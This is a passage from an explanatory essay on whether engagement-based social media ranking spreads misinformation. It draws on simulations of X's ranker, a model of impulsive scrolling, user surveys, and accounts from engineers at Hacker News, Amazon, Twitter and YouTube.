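Li and Gao partly tested this with their reconstruction of X's 2023 ranker. They compared tweets that linked to sites on lists of unreliable sources with tweets that linked to mainstream news. Putting all the weight on likes and retweets shifted exposure towards the unreliable sources, as Germano and colleagues would predict. Putting all the weight on replies and quotes shifted it towards mainstream news, but only about 7% as far as a redesigned formula did. About three quarters of the 2,083 sets of weights they tried were worse than the ones X had published, possibly in part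 because X's weights already strongly favoured replies.

This suggests giving less weight to likes and shares would help a little. However, Li and Gao kept users' behaviour fixed and didn't retrain the ranker, so their simulation leaves out most of the feedback that drives the other model. They also judged tweets by their source, though an unreliable site can publish a true story.

### How selection magnifies a weak correlation

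None of these mechanisms has to be strong to have a visible effect on a feed. Cunningham summarises the relationships he believes hold on most platforms in a table of correlations between five properties of a post:

| | Engagement | Quality | Sensitivity | Stated preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Retention** | + | + | 0 | + |
| **Engagement** | | − | + | + |
| **Quality** | | | 0 | 0 |
| **Sensitivity** | | | | + |

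Retention means how much seeing the post raises the chance that the user keeps coming back. Sensitivity means the post contains material such as nudity, abuse, hate speech or hyper-partisan politics. Stated preference is what users say when asked whether they want to see more posts of that kind. The table gives only the direction of each relationship, and it is based on Cunningham's reading of public evidence and his own experience, not on a single dataset.

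The negative correlation between engagement and quality could be quite weak. If it were −0.2, for example, differences in engagement would account for only 4% of the variation in quality. If you picked two posts at random, the more engaging one would be the worse one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if engagement and quality were unrelated.

But a platform doesn't pick posts at random. It picks the most engaging ones, and this makes the weak relationship matter much more. If engagement and quality both follow bell curves, then

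average quality of the chosen posts = correlation × average engagement of the chosen posts

with both averages in standard deviations from normal. The top 5% of posts by engagement are 2.06 standard deviations above average in engagement. Multiplying by −0.2 gives a quality of −0.41. The average post in this group is therefore worse than about two thirds of all posts.

The difference is larger at the extremes. The worst 5% of posts by quality would make up about 10.5% of the top group and the best 5% would make up less than 2%, a ratio of nearly six to one.

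The effect grows as the platform shows a smaller share of the available posts. In 2013 Facebook showed the typical user about one in five available stories, which would put average quality 0.28 standard deviations below normal. If a platform showed only the top 1%, average quality would be 0.53 standard deviations below normal. Recommending posts by strangers therefore increases the risk, because the platform is choosing from a much larger pool.

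These figures are only an illustration. A claim is usually either true or false, so truth doesn't follow a bell curve. The figures for the very best and worst posts depend on the shape of the curve. Platforms also use quality scores, which work in the opposite direction.

Engagement and quality both correlate positively with retention but negatively with each other. Similarly, people return to a restaurant because it is cheap or because the food is good, even though cheap restaurants tend to have worse food.

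This gives a platform a selfish reason to care about quality. Cunningham has a formula for how much weight to give each property when predicting retention. Suppose retention has a correlation of 0.3 with engagement and 0.1 with quality. If engagement and quality were uncorrelated, quality should get a third as much weight as engagement. If their correlation is −0.2, quality should get half as much. The more that ranking by engagement lowers quality, the more the platform gains by correcting for it.

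### True posts can be engaging too

A good deal of evidence suggests that people prefer to share true things. *The illusory truth effect leads to the spread of misinformation* reports an experiment in which participants shared true statements more than false ones. They also shared statements more if they had seen them before, whether or not the statements were true. This could help posts that are already popular, since people are more likely to see them twice. In the experiment by Shevchenko and colleagues, students said they would share 11% of true items and 7% of false ones. But they had just rated each item's accuracy, and people who have been thinking about accuracy tend to share fewer falsehoods.

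The figures from X show the same pattern without any such prompt. In Li and Gao's data from the 2024 US election, tweets linking to unreliable sources got on average a third as many views as tweets linking to mainstream news, and drew less engagement in total. Mainstream outlets probably have more followers, which would explain some of the gap, but the data still show that unreliable posts don't automatically get more views or engagement.

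Li and Gao then compared tweets that had received the same total engagement. The unreliable tweets had more retweets on average (3.7, compared with 3.2 for mainstream tweets) and fewer replies (1.6, compared with 2.1). Replies made up 33% of all replies, retweets and quotes for the unreliable tweets, compared with 46% for the mainstream ones. This is the reverse of the invented example in which a provocative falsehood rose because of its comments. It fits the idea that falsehoods benefit when people act hastily, since a retweet takes only a click and less thought than a reply. A high weight on replies may therefore promote falsehoods less than critics of the 2018 Facebook change might expect, at least on X.

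The advantage may also change with the news. *Measuring the co-evolution of online engagement with (mis)information and its visibility* (2025) examined more than 100 million retweets about COVID over three years. Accounts that shared factual content gained followers in bursts during major events, such as vaccine rollouts. Accounts that shared misleading content tended to grow faster the rest of the time. Perhaps people look for reliable sources when they have a decision to make and are more easily entertained otherwise. The study tracked followers, though, and people follow accounts for many reasons besides accuracy.

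Platform staff have also found that the relationship between quality and engagement varies. Many participants in the workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues said they had seen negative correlations large enough to be a serious problem, but not everywhere. Several said the negative correlation was stronger for political and health posts, and others said it was especially strong for posts that had passed through long chains of reshares. An average over all posts could therefore look harmless even if engagement favored low-quality posts about vaccines.

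### Do deceived users leave?

If low-quality posts drive people away, a platform that wants to keep its users should eventually stop promoting such posts. YouTube has some evidence of this. When it lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or "tabloid-style", watch time fell by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group. Similarly, activity rose at first and later fell in Facebook's long test with fewer quality scores.

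Users can leave a platform, which limits the harm, but in the model by Germano and colleagues they never stop clicking. A platform that accounted for departures might choose a lower η than the model suggests.

But the evidence concerns things that users can notice, such as clickbait and pages full of adverts. A reader who believes a false article about heart damage, like the viewer who believes a false documentary, may feel well served and come back the next day. Cunningham expects misinformation to reduce retention because it isn't true, but he adds that it often supports the viewer's political prejudices. Misinformation could easily retain more users by flattering their prejudices than it loses by being false.

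### Posts the platform has already filtered

Some of the negative correlation between engagement and quality may be an artifact of the ranking. Cunningham points out that researchers usually study posts that users have seen, which have already passed through the platform's filters.

Suppose there are 100 available posts. Half are engaging and half are dull, half are good and half are bad, and the two properties are unrelated, so there are 25 posts of each kind. The platform shows a post if it is engaging or good, and leaves out the 25 that are both dull and bad:

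| | Good | Bad | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaging posts shown | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| Dull posts shown | 25 | 0 | 100% |

Engaging posts are no worse than the rest of the pool. Among the 75 posts on display, though, engagement and quality have a correlation of −0.5. This happens only because the platform has hidden the dull posts that are also bad, so the dull posts still on display look good. Anyone who studied just the displayed posts might conclude that engaging posts tend to be bad.

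Cunningham raises this problem about one of the leaked Facebook analyses he cites to support his argument. He couldn't tell from the document whether it covered all the available posts or only the ones users saw.

Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one doesn't isolate the effect of ranking by engagement. In two such comparisons, the chronological feed contained more low-quality material, but this could be because quality scores had reduced it in the ranked feed. Ranking by engagement alone might still have made the feed worse.

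The workshop participants knew about these difficulties and still felt there was often enough evidence of a real negative relationship. They may well be right, since the companies can see much more than outsiders. A platform could check by randomly sampling all the posts available to its users, including those it never showed them, and asking raters to judge the quality of each post without seeing how popular it was. Outside researchers can rarely do this because they seldom have access to the posts the platform left out.

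## Do people want what they engage with?

The main defence of engagement-based ranking is that people's behaviour shows what they want. Economists call this inference revealed preference. Someone who orders fish every week, for example, probably likes fish. If the inference holds for feeds, a platform that ranks by predicted engagement gives people more of what they want, and critics of the result mostly object to other people's taste.

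### The case for trusting behaviour

Mark Zuckerberg testified in February 2026 at a Los Angeles trial over whether Instagram and YouTube addict and harm children. He said his "basic assumption" was that people use a thing more when it is valuable to them (Huamani and Ortutay 2026, *Zuckerberg on whether addictive things get used more*). The opposing lawyer, Mark Lanier, asked whether people also use a thing more when it is addictive. "I'm not sure what to say to that," Zuckerberg replied. Lanier also showed the jury internal milestones that had daily Instagram use rising from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 by 2026. Zuckerberg called time spent a "proxy" for whether users find the platform valuable (Daily Journal, *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial*).

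A stronger version of the defence is based on long-run use. CCStartup's *Zuckerberg testifies in front of jury during social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg granted that something bad for people might raise their time on Instagram for a while, but said that unhappy users would stop coming. In Tech Policy Press' *Ranking content on signals other than user engagement*, Jonathan Stray, a co-author of the 2024 workshop paper, similarly argues that people who return to a product for months or years are probably getting something out of it. This version also fits Eckles's (2021) *Testimony* to the US Senate, in which he said that established platforms use many signals and typically don't just maximise short-run engagement.

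In May 2018 a Facebook employee wrote an internal presentation called "Is Ranking Good?". The employee answered "Probably", added that even asking felt "slightly blasphemous", and called the evidence for ranking "extensive, and nearly universal". Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, summarise this as people liking ranked feeds more than chronological ones. But the evidence they quote is that usage and engagement dropped immediately wherever Facebook turned ranking off. This shows that people use ranked feeds more, but concluding that they prefer them assumes that use reveals preference, which is the point in dispute.

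A test from February 2018 gives the defence better support. *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (Techdirt, 2021) reports that a Facebook researcher almost entirely turned off ranking for 0.05% of users, and those users hid 50% more posts. Hiding a post is closer to stating an opinion than clicking on one is. But the same users also spent more time scrolling through the feed for something interesting, and saw more ads. (Time in the feed isn't the same as total time on Facebook, which fell slightly in the ten-day test that year.) They spent longer in a feed they apparently liked less, which is evidence against using time as a proxy for value.

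Tests like this may also be unfair to the chronological feed. The presentation "Is Ranking Good?" argued that ranking lets people add dull Facebook friends with almost no effect on their feeds, because those friends' posts rarely appear. Accepting a friend request then comes to mean "I might conceivably care about something you share someday". When Facebook turns ranking off, all of these friends' posts arrive at once, and the user never chose her friends with that in mind. Other employees disagreed with the presentation in the comments. squidgetx (2023), in *More on experimental equilibrium effects*, recalls a similar experiment at an unnamed social media company that lasted only a few weeks. That is probably too short for most people to prune their lists.

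### Two selves and a bowl of potato chips

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) introduce a mathematical model of feeds with the example of a party guest who eats nearly all the potato chips in front of him. The host might conclude that the guest loves them and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will move it out of reach. They assume that the platform, like a well-meaning host, wants to make users happy but can only observe what they do.

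In the model, a user looks at one item after another, and two selves share control of whether she continues. The deliberate self gets an average value of v from each item until it has had enough. After each item, it wants to continue with probability q, so it wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. For each item she looks at, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever else she could be doing.

The impulsive self reacts faster. After each item, there is a probability p that it grabs the next one, and then the user carries on whether or not the deliberate self wants to. The paper's word for p is "moreishness". Once the deliberate self has had enough, the user sees another p/(1 − p) items on average before the impulse lets go. These extra items are worth nothing to the deliberate self and still cost W each. Therefore:

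average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

For example, suppose a user's deliberate self wants five items on average (q = 0.8), and each gives her a benefit of 2 but takes time she values at 1. Her net benefit from those five items is 5. If p is 0.5, she sees one extra item on average, so the session lasts six items and her net benefit falls to 4. If p is 0.9, she sees nine extra items on average, so the session lasts 14 items and she ends up 4 worse off than if she had never opened the app.

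| Chance of impulsive continuation (p) | Unwanted items | Session length | Net benefit of a visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | +5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | +4 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 9 | +1 |
| 0.83 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | −4 |

A platform that measured only session length would count the change from six items to 14 as a great success. Better posts could also produce a 14-item session if they made her want 13 items instead of five, with p still at 0.5, but then her net benefit would be 12. The platform can't distinguish these two cases by session length alone.

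In the paper, a user who foresees a loss, like the one in the last row of the table, doesn't visit. The model assumes that her deliberate self decides whether to open the app and can estimate how a visit will turn out. Once p passes 0.83, she stays away and her engagement drops straight from ten items to zero. Kleinberg and his co-authors compare this to going "cold turkey", and remark that the people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users. Only a user who misjudged the feed would suffer the loss of 4, perhaps because she remembered it from when p was 0.5.

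Within the model, Zuckerberg is right that in the long run people leave a feed that makes them worse off. But this gives them only limited protection, because a platform that maximises session length will raise p until the user is just about to quit. She then keeps coming back for ten items at a time and gains nothing overall. Stray's point also holds, since the user benefits from her first five items, but the next five cancel that benefit.

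Moreish posts can be good for the user if they are also more valuable to her. Suppose the value of each item is 2 + p instead of 2. Her net benefit then peaks at about 6.5 when p is about 0.55, which is more than she would get with no impulsive self. Engagement and benefit rise together up to that point, but engagement then keeps rising until the session is about 14.5 items long, by which time her benefit has fallen to zero.

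The paper proves that engagement can mislead a platform in only two ways. The most engaging posts may be more moreish than those that would be best for the user, or they may hold her interest for longer while giving her less per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. If nothing on the platform is very moreish and the items are about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising her benefit. A platform could find out which situation it is in by surveying people after their sessions. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the posts are probably valuable but also moreish.

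This is all theoretical, and the paper doesn't estimate p for any real feed. It also defines what people want as what their deliberate self wants, which not everyone will accept. Economists often trust behaviour over survey answers, because people may say what sounds respectable and then do something else. Someone who tells a researcher that she wants more documentaries may actually prefer gossip.

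*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* reports an experiment that compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more, but they felt their time was less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. It is less clear whether they would really have stayed away, since their willingness to return was measured by a survey.

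### Asking Twitter users about their own tweets

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) is probably the best direct test of the defence on a real platform. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users through an online crowd-working site. Each user installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their ranked feed and covered the screen while it did so. At the same moment, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts that user followed. The user then saw all of these tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

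Most audits don't include the last question. If a ranked feed contains more angry tweets than a chronological one, the ranking may be exploiting a weakness in the user, or she may prefer the angrier tweets from the people she follows and have no other way to ask for them. Asking her about each tweet might show which explanation is right, which comparing the feeds can't do.

The differences between the two feeds, in standard deviations, were:

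| What users rated | Ranked feed compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

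If the ratings followed a bell curve, the first figure would mean that the average tweet in the ranked feed was angrier than about 68% of tweets in the chronological feed. The researchers had predicted that the ranked feed would leave readers happier and less angry, because platforms test their rankings for retention. Readers did feel slightly happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

For tweets in general, the evidence only weakly supports the defence that people want what they engage with. Users said they wanted the tweets Twitter's algorithm picked just 0.06 standard deviations more than those in a newest-first feed, which doesn't try to predict what they want. They wanted the political tweets it picked less than the newest ones, which contradicts the defence. Some users may have been embarrassed to admit that they like angry politics, but that doesn't easily explain why the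 algorithm's picks also made them feel worse.

Milli and her colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted more like it, −1 if the user did not, and 0 if the user was indifferent, then kept the ten highest-scoring of about twenty. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this feed had less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and fewer partisan or hostile tweets.

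Most of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. The fall in partisan tweets came almost entirely from showing fewer tweets by the user's opponents. So people's stated preferences were less hostile than their clicks, but still partisan. The researchers partly fixed this by choosing less hostile tweets, instead of random ones, when several tied for a place. Hostility then fell much further, and users didn't see more from their own side.

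The third feed had only about twenty tweets to draw on, and Twitter's algorithm had picked half of them. A platform with millions of tweets could perhaps have found some polite tweets from political opponents. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users as a whole, and each person rated about twenty tweets in a row, which is tiring.

Rating tweets one at a time may also miss part of what people want. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) studied young adults who use social media for news and found that they thought about the feed as a whole, including whether it balanced perspectives. A person can reject every tweet from the other party and still sincerely say she wants to hear both sides.

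### Values and replies on X

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, compared users' feeds with their basic values, which are more lasting than an opinion about one tweet. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American users of X, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. The users filled in a questionnaire about 19 of these values, such as tradition, caring and hedonism, from a list that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed. A browser extension collected each person's Following feed, which contains posts from accounts they chose, and their ranked For You feed. A language model then labelled the values that each post expressed.

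The researchers worked out which values the ranking amplified by looking at which posts from followed accounts were more likely to reach the For You feed. They then ordered the 19 values twice, once by importance to the user and once by amplification, and correlated the two lists. A correlation of 1 would mean that the lists were in the same order, and −1 that one was the reverse of the other.

People tended to follow accounts that shared their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the correlation between their values and what the ranking amplified was −0.15 overall, −0.229 for Democrats and −0.041 for Republicans. A replication found −0.199 for Democrats and +0.037 for Republicans, so the ranking may amplify content that is somewhat opposed to Democrats' values and roughly neutral to Republicans'.

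These correlations are weak, and a mismatch in values doesn't prove that a post is unwanted. Someone who cares a lot about kindness may want to read about a cruel new law. But a negative correlation is strange for a system that is supposed to learn what each person likes. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) similarly found that when people chose the values they wanted in their feeds, the resulting order was uncorrelated with the engagement ranking.

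Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are to blame. They correlated users' values with the values in posts that the users engaged with over the next 24 hours:

| Action | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reply | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People liked and reposted what they agreed with, but they also replied to argue. Twitter's 2023 weights favoured replies heavily over likes, so a few arguments could lead the ranking to show a user more posts she would argue with, as if she wanted them. If Democrats on X see more posts they object to, this loop would affect them more.

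Most engagement in the study was likes and reposts, and those matched people's values. Only replies didn't, and they made up 6.8% of the engagement. These figures don't support the broader claim in Stanford's public summary of the research, *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*, that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with.

The evidence about replies is also limited. It comes from 961 actions by 149 people, probably including only about 65 replies, split between two parties. According to the paper, nobody has yet tested the mechanism causally. At least part of the party gap also has a simpler explanation. Posts with many likes, reposts and replies across X tended to match Republicans' values better than Democrats', and rankers rely heavily on how other people have engaged with a post. Democrats could therefore get a badly matched feed without replying to anything.

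However, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, agreed about the replies. He wrote in response to the study that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of people seeing ragebait, meaning posts designed to make them angry. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company had just multiplied the predictor by 15 for posts by friends, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. He didn't explain how X measured ragebait, but if he is even roughly right, X had been treating a lot of arguments as a sign of interest.

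### Why asking people doesn't settle what is true

Asking people what they want may correct for impulse but not for error, because a reader who believes a false post may sincerely call it informative. Suppose the stranger's claim about the vaccine and heart damage is false, but 60% of readers believe it and call it informative, while 40% call the doctor's accurate but familiar reassurance informative. A ranking based on the survey would put the false post first. In Cunningham's table of correlations, stated preference has no correlation with quality.

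People can still care about accuracy. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* named trustworthiness as one of the things they wanted, and weighed it against relevance. But wanting trustworthy posts doesn't enable people to recognise them. Someone who thinks carefully about a post has no more access to evidence, such as medical records, than someone who reacts on impulse.

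Ranking posts by stated preferences could even make some errors harder to correct. The feed that Milli and colleagues built from users' own ratings showed users fewer posts from the other political side. When a false story flatters one party, the people most eager to correct it usually support the other. A user who gets the political posts she asks for may therefore see fewer corrections.

Ranking posts by what people value may also require different weights from ranking them by reliability. In Epstein's data, likes and reposts matched users' values much better than replies did. But in Li and Gao's simulation, likes and retweets were the actions that favoured unreliable sources. If both results hold up, a platform that gave replies less weight to better match its users' values might also show them more posts from unreliable sites.

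## What did the builders of early ranking systems notice?

Platforms publish few of their own test results, so the engineers who built their rankers are useful witnesses. They knew what the company wanted the ranker to maximise, and some saw ideas fail because they made a metric worse. But only a handful have spoken in public, and an engineer who saw no harm has little reason to give an interview. Some spoke roughly ten years later, when the harm was already in the news and their earlier views would have been hard to remember.

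### Voting at Hacker News

Paul Graham wrote about Hacker News while he was running it, so his account doesn't rely on memories from years earlier. Graham, a co-founder of the startup investor Y Combinator, launched the site in February 2007. Its users submit links and vote on them, and the votes help decide what reaches the front page. Two years later, weekday traffic had grown from about 1,600 visitors to 22,000. *What I've Learned from Hacker News* (Graham, 2009), written at that point, describes what he called the Fluff Principle. He argued that on a site where users vote, the links that are easiest to judge will take over unless somebody prevents it.

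Deciding whether a new theorem deserves a vote takes some work. Judging an amusing cartoon takes less, and a rant with a rallying cry for a title takes none, because people vote for it without reading it. Suppose 100 people see each link. Thirty like the rant's title and vote for it at once, while only ten work through the theorem, and nine of them vote for it. The rant wins 30 votes to 9, although 90% of the people who judged the theorem approved of it.

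Graham's principle also implies that a post is at a disadvantage if its main merit is accuracy, because checking a claim is slow. He didn't claim that false posts outrank true ones, and plenty of fluff is true.

Hacker News used rules and editors as well as votes. It banned political diatribes and pictures of kittens, and its editors removed empty rants, rewrote sensational titles and sometimes blocked whole sites. Graham reported that the front page had held up better than he expected, though he wasn't sure why. He could be strict because the site was a side project and he didn't want it to grow as large as Reddit. A company that depended on advertising would have lost revenue under the same rules.

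### Recommendations at Amazon

Graham worried mostly about real people voting carelessly. Greg Linden, who says he invented Amazon's recommendation algorithm, worries more about fake crowds and about managers who choose the wrong target. In *Book excerpt*, Linden (2023) recalls being one of a couple of dozen software engineers at the company in 1997. His team used customers' purchases to suggest books to other customers.

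In the proposal for the same unpublished book, Linden (2023) recalls that the team was optimistic and hoped for an internet that would be "a joyful playground of knowledge and discovery". He doesn't mention a misinformation problem at that time, and there may not have been much of one. Buying a book costs money, so a purchase is a better sign of interest than a like and more expensive to fake.

Linden explained what went wrong much later, after he had also worked with executives at Microsoft and Netflix. He attributes it in part to fraud. Someone can create a few hundred accounts and have them all like and share the same post, and a ranker that counts likes will count them as hundreds of real people. He also attributes it to how companies improve their rankers. A team gradually adjusts the algorithm to do better on whatever metric its executives have picked, and the metric ends up mattering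 more than the algorithm. If the metric is engagement, a long series of changes that each look reasonable can fill a feed with scams, even though nobody chose that result. He adds that even a company's rules for promoting staff can contribute to the problem.

This fits the short launch tests and engagement targets that people from other platforms have described. Linden's remedy is less well supported. Linden (2024), in another *Book excerpt*, says that some companies made more money because they stopped optimising for engagement, but he names none of them and gives no figures. He could be right, since better quality eventually increased use in some tests at both YouTube and Facebook, but those tests measured activity and watch time instead of profit.

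### The retweet button

Chris Wetherell led the team that built Twitter's retweet button in 2009. He had built Google Reader, a service for following websites, and Twitter hired him for his knowledge of how information spreads. Retweeting is one of the actions that Twitter's ranker later learned to predict, though the button itself doesn't rank posts.

Before Twitter had a retweet button, people copied a tweet, pasted it into a new one and typed "RT" and the author's name. Wetherell, who developed the button, told BuzzFeed News in 2019 that his colleagues talked about earthquakes and other emergencies, when fast sharing would help. He hoped the button would amplify people who were seldom heard. The question of what people were sharing came up only two or three times. According to the BBC's *Twitter's retweet inventor says idea was 'loaded weapon'*, he said nobody at Twitter had anticipated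 how the button would change people's behaviour.

Wetherell became alarmed in 2014, during Gamergate, a harassment campaign against women in the games industry. Participants used retweets to spread false stories about their targets faster than the targets could answer. When he raised this with a small group of social media engineers, one of them told him, "This is not something we need to think about." Five years later, he publicly compared releasing the retweet button to handing a four-year-old a loaded weapon.

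The technologist Andy Baio, whose analysis BuzzFeed News cites, found that about 69% of 316,669 Gamergate tweets over three days were retweets. Without the same figure for other subjects, such as football, this doesn't show that Gamergate depended more than they did on the retweet button.

Twitter still showed tweets newest first in 2014, so these stories spread without engagement-based ranking. Wetherell's account is therefore better evidence about easy sharing than about ranking. He thinks that copying and pasting had made people look, at least for a moment, at what they were passing on. Li and Gao later found that tweets linking to unreliable sources drew more retweets and fewer replies, which is consistent with this. Jason Goldman, Twitter's head of product when Wetherell built the button, put more blame on retweeting with a comment, because it lets people mock a tweet in front of their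 own followers. That feature might well do its damage by spreading contempt, whereas the plain retweet spreads falsehoods.

### Guillaume Chaslot at YouTube

Guillaume Chaslot, a French programmer with a doctorate in computer science, is the best-known of these witnesses. In *The Toxic Potential of YouTube's Feedback Loop*, a 2019 essay for Wired, he writes that he worked on YouTube's recommendations from 2010 to 2011 and that one of his main tasks was to increase the time people spent on the site. "At the time, this pursuit seemed harmless," he says. He now thinks the work had unintended but predictable consequences.

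While he was there, he built a prototype to broaden what people saw. As he described it to MIT Technology Review in 2018, someone who searched for "Ford Focus" would first get results about that car, then, further down the page, results about cars in general, and then results about something else she had once searched for, such as ice skating. *An enigmatic algorithm* (klaudjaz, 2019) reports, from an interview he gave to NBC News, that the company ended his work on more diverse recommendations because they did worse on watch time. He also told the Columbia Journalism Review that YouTube rejected all his proposals for recommending better videos, and that "there was very little effort put into quality" (quoted by the journalist Mathew Ingram).

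Chaslot's accounts differ on how much he noticed at the time. He told KQED, a public broadcaster in California, that while working on the algorithms he had found them promoting flat-earth and anti-vaccine videos, and that this disturbed him. That is hard to reconcile with a pursuit that "seemed harmless". According to a press report quoted in *But there are so many of them*, he discovered how severe the problem was on a long bus ride through France in 2014, when the man in the next seat was watching one video after another about a secret government plan to kill a quarter of the population.

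The prototype suggests a way to reconcile these accounts. It addressed the narrowness of recommendations but not their accuracy, since moving someone from the Ford Focus to ice skating does not make them better informed about either. Chaslot probably noticed in 2010 or 2011 that recommendations kept giving people more of the same, and perhaps saw some bad examples, but understood only later how much falsehood this could spread.

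It is also unclear why he left. He says Google fired him in 2013 for trying to give users more control over recommendations, and Google didn't address this when MIT Technology Review asked. EU DisinfoLab's *The many faces fighting disinformation* says he left after failing to convince his colleagues. Either way, he had a grievance, so readers should be cautious about his account of his managers' motives. The grievance matters less for the claim that the team pursued watch time, which YouTube has largely confirmed.

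### Which came first, the goal or the formula?

YouTube moved its ranking from clicks to watch time in 2012, but Chaslot describes a watch-time goal in 2010 and 2011. Clive Thompson's *YouTube's Plot to Silence Conspiracy Theories* (2020), which draws on interviews at the company, helps resolve the discrepancy.

| Year | Chaslot | YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Starts work on recommendations | Favours videos with many views and videos that people with similar viewing habits watched |
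| 2011 | Builds his prototype, then moves to advertising at Google | Cristos Goodrow takes over search and recommendations |
| 2012 | Still at Google | Replaces clicks with watch time in its ranking and sets a goal of a billion hours a day |
| 2013 | Leaves Google | |
| 2016 | Begins tracking recommendations from outside | Reaches the billion-hour goal in October |

A company can want people to spend more time on its site before its formula predicts watch time. In 2010 the engineers could have hoped that recommending popular videos would keep people watching, and judged their changes by whether people watched for longer. Goodrow noticed that relying on views served this goal poorly, because videos could get them with misleading thumbnails. The switch to watch time therefore brought the formula closer to a goal the company already had. Chaslot may also have mixed up the two periods, since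 he was still at Google when the switch happened.

The billion-hour goal came after Chaslot's time on the team. People were watching about 100 million hours a day in 2012, so YouTube was aiming for a tenfold increase in about four years. Thompson recounts that Susan Wojcicki, who became chief executive in 2014, later called the goal "a religion at YouTube". If ranking by watch time did spread falsehoods, it probably did most of the damage in these years, when Chaslot could no longer see the test results.

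### The video that says everyone else is lying

Chaslot's central argument is that watch time would favour conspiracy theories in particular because they discredit other media. If a video persuades a man that newspapers, scientists and television are lying to him, he has less reason to read or watch them, so he spends the time on YouTube instead. In the KQED interview Chaslot called this "a super-cool win" for the algorithm.

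YouTube's 2016 design ranked each video by how long it predicted the viewer would watch it. That prediction wouldn't directly include any extra hours the video led him to spend on the site over the following month. But those hours would enter his viewing history, and the ranker would then predict that he would watch similar videos to the end. If two versions of the ranker were compared on total watch time, the test could also favour the version that led more viewers to spend extra hours on the site.

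The argument holds even if most viewers don't like the videos. If YouTube recommends one to 100 people, two might be convinced and each watch an extra hour a day, while the other 98 are put off and each watch one minute less. Total watch time would rise by 22 minutes a day, even though the recommendation was worse for 98% of the viewers.

Goodrow told Thompson that YouTube saw no evidence that extreme content or misinformation was "on average" more engaging than other content. In the imaginary case, he could be right about the average video while Chaslot was right about the total. To settle the question, YouTube would have to publish how people's viewing changed in the weeks after they saw such a video, compared with a random group who didn't. Chaslot's mechanism is plausible, but he doesn't cite a test from his time at the company that showed it happening.

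### How AlgoTransparency collected recommendations

Chaslot began tracking recommendations from the outside in 2016, and later published the results on a website called AlgoTransparency. His program searched YouTube for a phrase, opened a result, and then followed the top video in the "Up next" list. It did this many times, using an account with no viewing history, and averaged the results. The site describes a way to imitate the program by hand, which is to search for a candidate's name and then click the first recommendation six times in a row.

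In a 2017 post, he reported that 90% of the videos recommended for a question about whether the Earth is flat or round promoted the flat-earth theory. About 70% of those recommended for climate change called it a hoax, while 25% of the first twenty Google results for a similar question denied global warming. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *Youtube and alternative facts* (2017) gives these figures in a summary of his post and quotes him saying that YouTube was "not doing this on purpose". According to The Markup (2022), he had earlier found that more than 80% of recommended videos on the eve of the 2016 US election favoured Donald Trump, whether the program first searched for "Trump" or "Clinton".

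These results show that YouTube was recommending many false videos to people who asked about certain subjects, but they don't show that watch time was the cause. Hardly anyone makes a video to prove that the Earth is round, so a recommender that picked at random from videos about the Earth's shape might also have found mostly flat-earth ones. Similarly, the election figure needs a comparison with all the videos about the candidates. The gap between Google and YouTube on climate change is stronger evidence, but Google was searching the whole web, not just YouTube.

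Chaslot also chose the search phrases himself, and the program always clicked on a recommendation. If real viewers accepted the top recommendation half the time, fewer than 2% would follow six in a row. Real viewers also have histories, which could make their recommendations better or worse than the ones an empty account gets. And the program couldn't measure how many views came from recommendations. Chaslot acknowledged that YouTube might have recommended one video with 2.5 million views 50 million times, or 500,000 times before people shared it among themselves.

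YouTube replied in 2018 that its system had "changed substantially" since Chaslot worked there. It said the system had once focused on watch time but now also considered how satisfied people were, using surveys, likes and dislikes. A year later, Google told TNW for its article *'YouTube recommendations are toxic,' says dev who worked on the algorithm* (2019) that it hadn't been able to reproduce Chaslot's results. Chaslot answered that the company could settle the matter by publishing what it recommends. His answer is fair, since only YouTube has the data, but it doesn't make his figures more representative.

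### The 2019 change

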